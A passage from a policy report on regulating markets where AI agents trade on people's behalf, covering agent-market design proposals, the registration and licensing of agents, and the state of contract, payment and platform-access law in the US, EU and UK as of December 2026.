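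An agent-traded good can reasonably be called interchangeable if a buyer would accept it from any seller without asking a question. Data storage and bulk computing time on a common type of processor might qualify. Answers from a particular open-weight model, which several companies can run, come close, but a company could secretly run a compressed version that costs less to run and gives worse answers. Translation, data labeling and catering clearly don't qualify.

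A three-quote rule could suit goods that fail this test, provided buyers can compare the offers. It might help agents more than it helped swap traders, because most of the models in *Magentic Marketplace* usually took the first offer. A platform could hold all replies until three had arrived, but it would need to know who owned the sellers. Otherwise, one company could send all three replies under different names.

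US regulators have become less eager to impose such rules. In 2022 the SEC proposed making brokers expose some small investors' share orders to auctions, but it withdrew the plan in June 2025, as Aldridge notes.

### Designing agent markets in advance

Tomašev and colleagues think that without deliberate action, agents' trade will grow into a vast market with few barriers to the rest of the economy. They propose partly separating this market from the wider economy and giving each person's agent the same amount of a special currency to spend on shared resources such as computing time. If two agents wanted the same hotel room, one could give it up in exchange for some of the other's currency, then spend that on something its user cared about more. The aim is that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover currency to their own.

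Tomašev and colleagues would add several layers of supervision. Automated overseers would flag suspicious trades, and a second system could freeze accounts while it collected evidence. People would judge only the hardest cases. They want to test this first in small, supervised markets, such as one that manages a university campus's electricity.

They acknowledge several weaknesses. Giving agents equal currency doesn't make them equally good at bidding, and people without agents would have no say. In a traffic problem they cite, a planner who controlled most of the vehicles couldn't match the best results of competition. A tamper-proof record of every agent's actions would also expose a lot about the agents' principals. Cryptography could help by letting the pump maker's agent prove it can afford a purchase without revealing its budget.

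The overseers also pose risks, which the proposal covers in less detail. If they run on the same model as the agents, they may miss the same mistakes the agents miss. If they freeze hundreds of buyers at once, they could cause a crash like the one in 2010. Whoever keeps the records and issues the credentials would also be very hard to replace later.

A more general objection comes from the economics blog Knowledge Problem, which doesn't discuss this proposal but draws on Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. Much of the knowledge a market depends on is local, and people often learn what they want only when they see the result. The pump maker may not realize that its mechanics hate long sentences until they complain about the manual, so no regulator could have written that preference into a rule for buying translations.

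The objection is stronger against planning outcomes than against designing rules. The same post describes a test system for electricity in which cars, batteries and thermostats bid according to their owners' preferences, and a local market sets the price. Engineers designed the market, but households supplied the knowledge in the bids. Tomašev and colleagues' auctions could work similarly, but their idea of directing agents toward public missions, such as fighting climate change, would require much more central judgment.

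### Legal infrastructure for agents

Hadfield and Koh note that markets already depend on property, contract and company law, which was written for people. Registration is the simplest option they discuss. Another is legal personhood, which would let agents own assets and go to court in their own name. It would be hard to make sure an agent owned enough to pay for the damage it caused. If a data service's agent with only $300 sold the steel prices that cost the pump maker $20,000, the pump maker could recover at most $300 in court. Owners could then avoid liability by using agents with few assets.

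Hadfield and Koh also expect that some work may require licensed agents, much as legal work requires licensed lawyers. Regulators might let agents trade only on approved platforms or through approved protocols that allow monitoring. This could give regulators some of the tools they would have on an exchange without requiring one. It would also shield the approved platforms from unapproved competitors, and small developers might be unable to afford the licensing tests. Developers might also replace a version of an agent before a regulator had finished approving it.

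Finally, Hadfield and Koh argue that regulators need access to information that AI companies keep secret, including training data and methods, because testing the finished model isn't enough and outsiders can't afford to build their own copy. Even this might not work, since companies could manipulate what they share, as banks have tended to do with stress tests. Hadfield and Koh present most of these ideas as research questions, and they would probably agree that a regulator should try registration before licensing. A register costs less and doesn't require anyone to decide what a good agent is.

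### What the law says in December 2026

Existing law mostly treats an agent's purchase as its principal's. In nearly every US state, two programs can make a binding contract even if no person has looked at the terms. The Law Commission for England and Wales concluded in 2021 that existing law there could also handle automated contracts. EU countries largely have their own contract laws, and the EU's AI Act has no rule on who pays for an agent's bad purchase. A firm whose agent overpays for computing time will therefore usually bear the loss, unless its contract with the agent's provider says otherwise.

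Consumers have more protection, often from laws that have nothing to do with AI. In the EU and the UK, someone whose agent orders the wrong headphones from an online shop can usually return them within 14 days. The US has no such general federal right. For products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, a new EU directive will make companies liable for defective software that injures people or damages their property, but it won't cover a firm's lost profits.

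For payments, EU and UK rules generally make customers confirm their identity in two ways, such as with a phone and a fingerprint. An agent can't provide a fingerprint, so it has to rely on advance permission or on exemptions, such as those for small amounts. The bank usually has to refund an unauthorized payment, but this probably won't help someone whose agent bought the wrong headphones. US rules on debit payments deny a refund if the customer gave the card details to another person who then misused them, but it isn't clear how this applies to software agents.

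The leading US decision on access to platforms is in Amazon's case against Perplexity. The trial judge had held that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission even if the customer agreed (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The Ninth Circuit disagreed, and it doubted Amazon's claim under both federal and California computer-access law (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026). It was the first federal appeals court to apply the federal law to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The judges noted the limits of their holding (Mealey's, *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity*, 2026). The decision binds lower federal courts only in the western states, and it doesn't give agents a right to shop wherever they like.

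The EU comes closer to such a right. Under its Digital Markets Act, Amazon's marketplace must give customers and outside companies they authorize continuous access to the customers' data. An agent could use this to get a customer's purchase history, but the law doesn't clearly entitle it to place orders. UK law lets the competition authority impose rules on companies with lasting market power. The authority's first decisions under that law, in October 2025, covered Google and Apple.

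### Where nobody is clearly in charge

Under current law, financial regulators in the US, the EU and the UK probably could not require an exchange for computing hours to get a license, halt trading or limit positions. In the US, the CFTC licenses venues for futures and swaps. It can generally pursue fraud and manipulation in commodities sold for immediate delivery, but it doesn't supervise that market day to day. An exchange that sold computing hours for delivery next month might come under the CFTC, depending on whether buyers actually took delivery. Competition and consumer authorities could act against a cartel or a fraud, usually after the harm had occurred.

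Direct deals leave other gaps in oversight. An x402 facilitator doesn't necessarily hold anyone's money, so some payment laws may not cover it. If an unregistered agent whose wallet isn't tied to any country cheats the pump maker, the police may not be able to find anyone to investigate, even if they have the power to do so.

Lawmakers could close the first gap without classifying computing hours as a financial product. The EU has a separate law for wholesale electricity and gas, which covers energy for immediate delivery as well as futures. It requires traders to register and report their deals, and it forbids manipulation wherever they trade, including in direct negotiation. A similar law for bulk computing could let regulators identify the traders and collect prices before anyone decided whether those traders should use an exchange. It would help much less with translation and other custom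 work, because a regulator could collect every price and still not know which were unfair.
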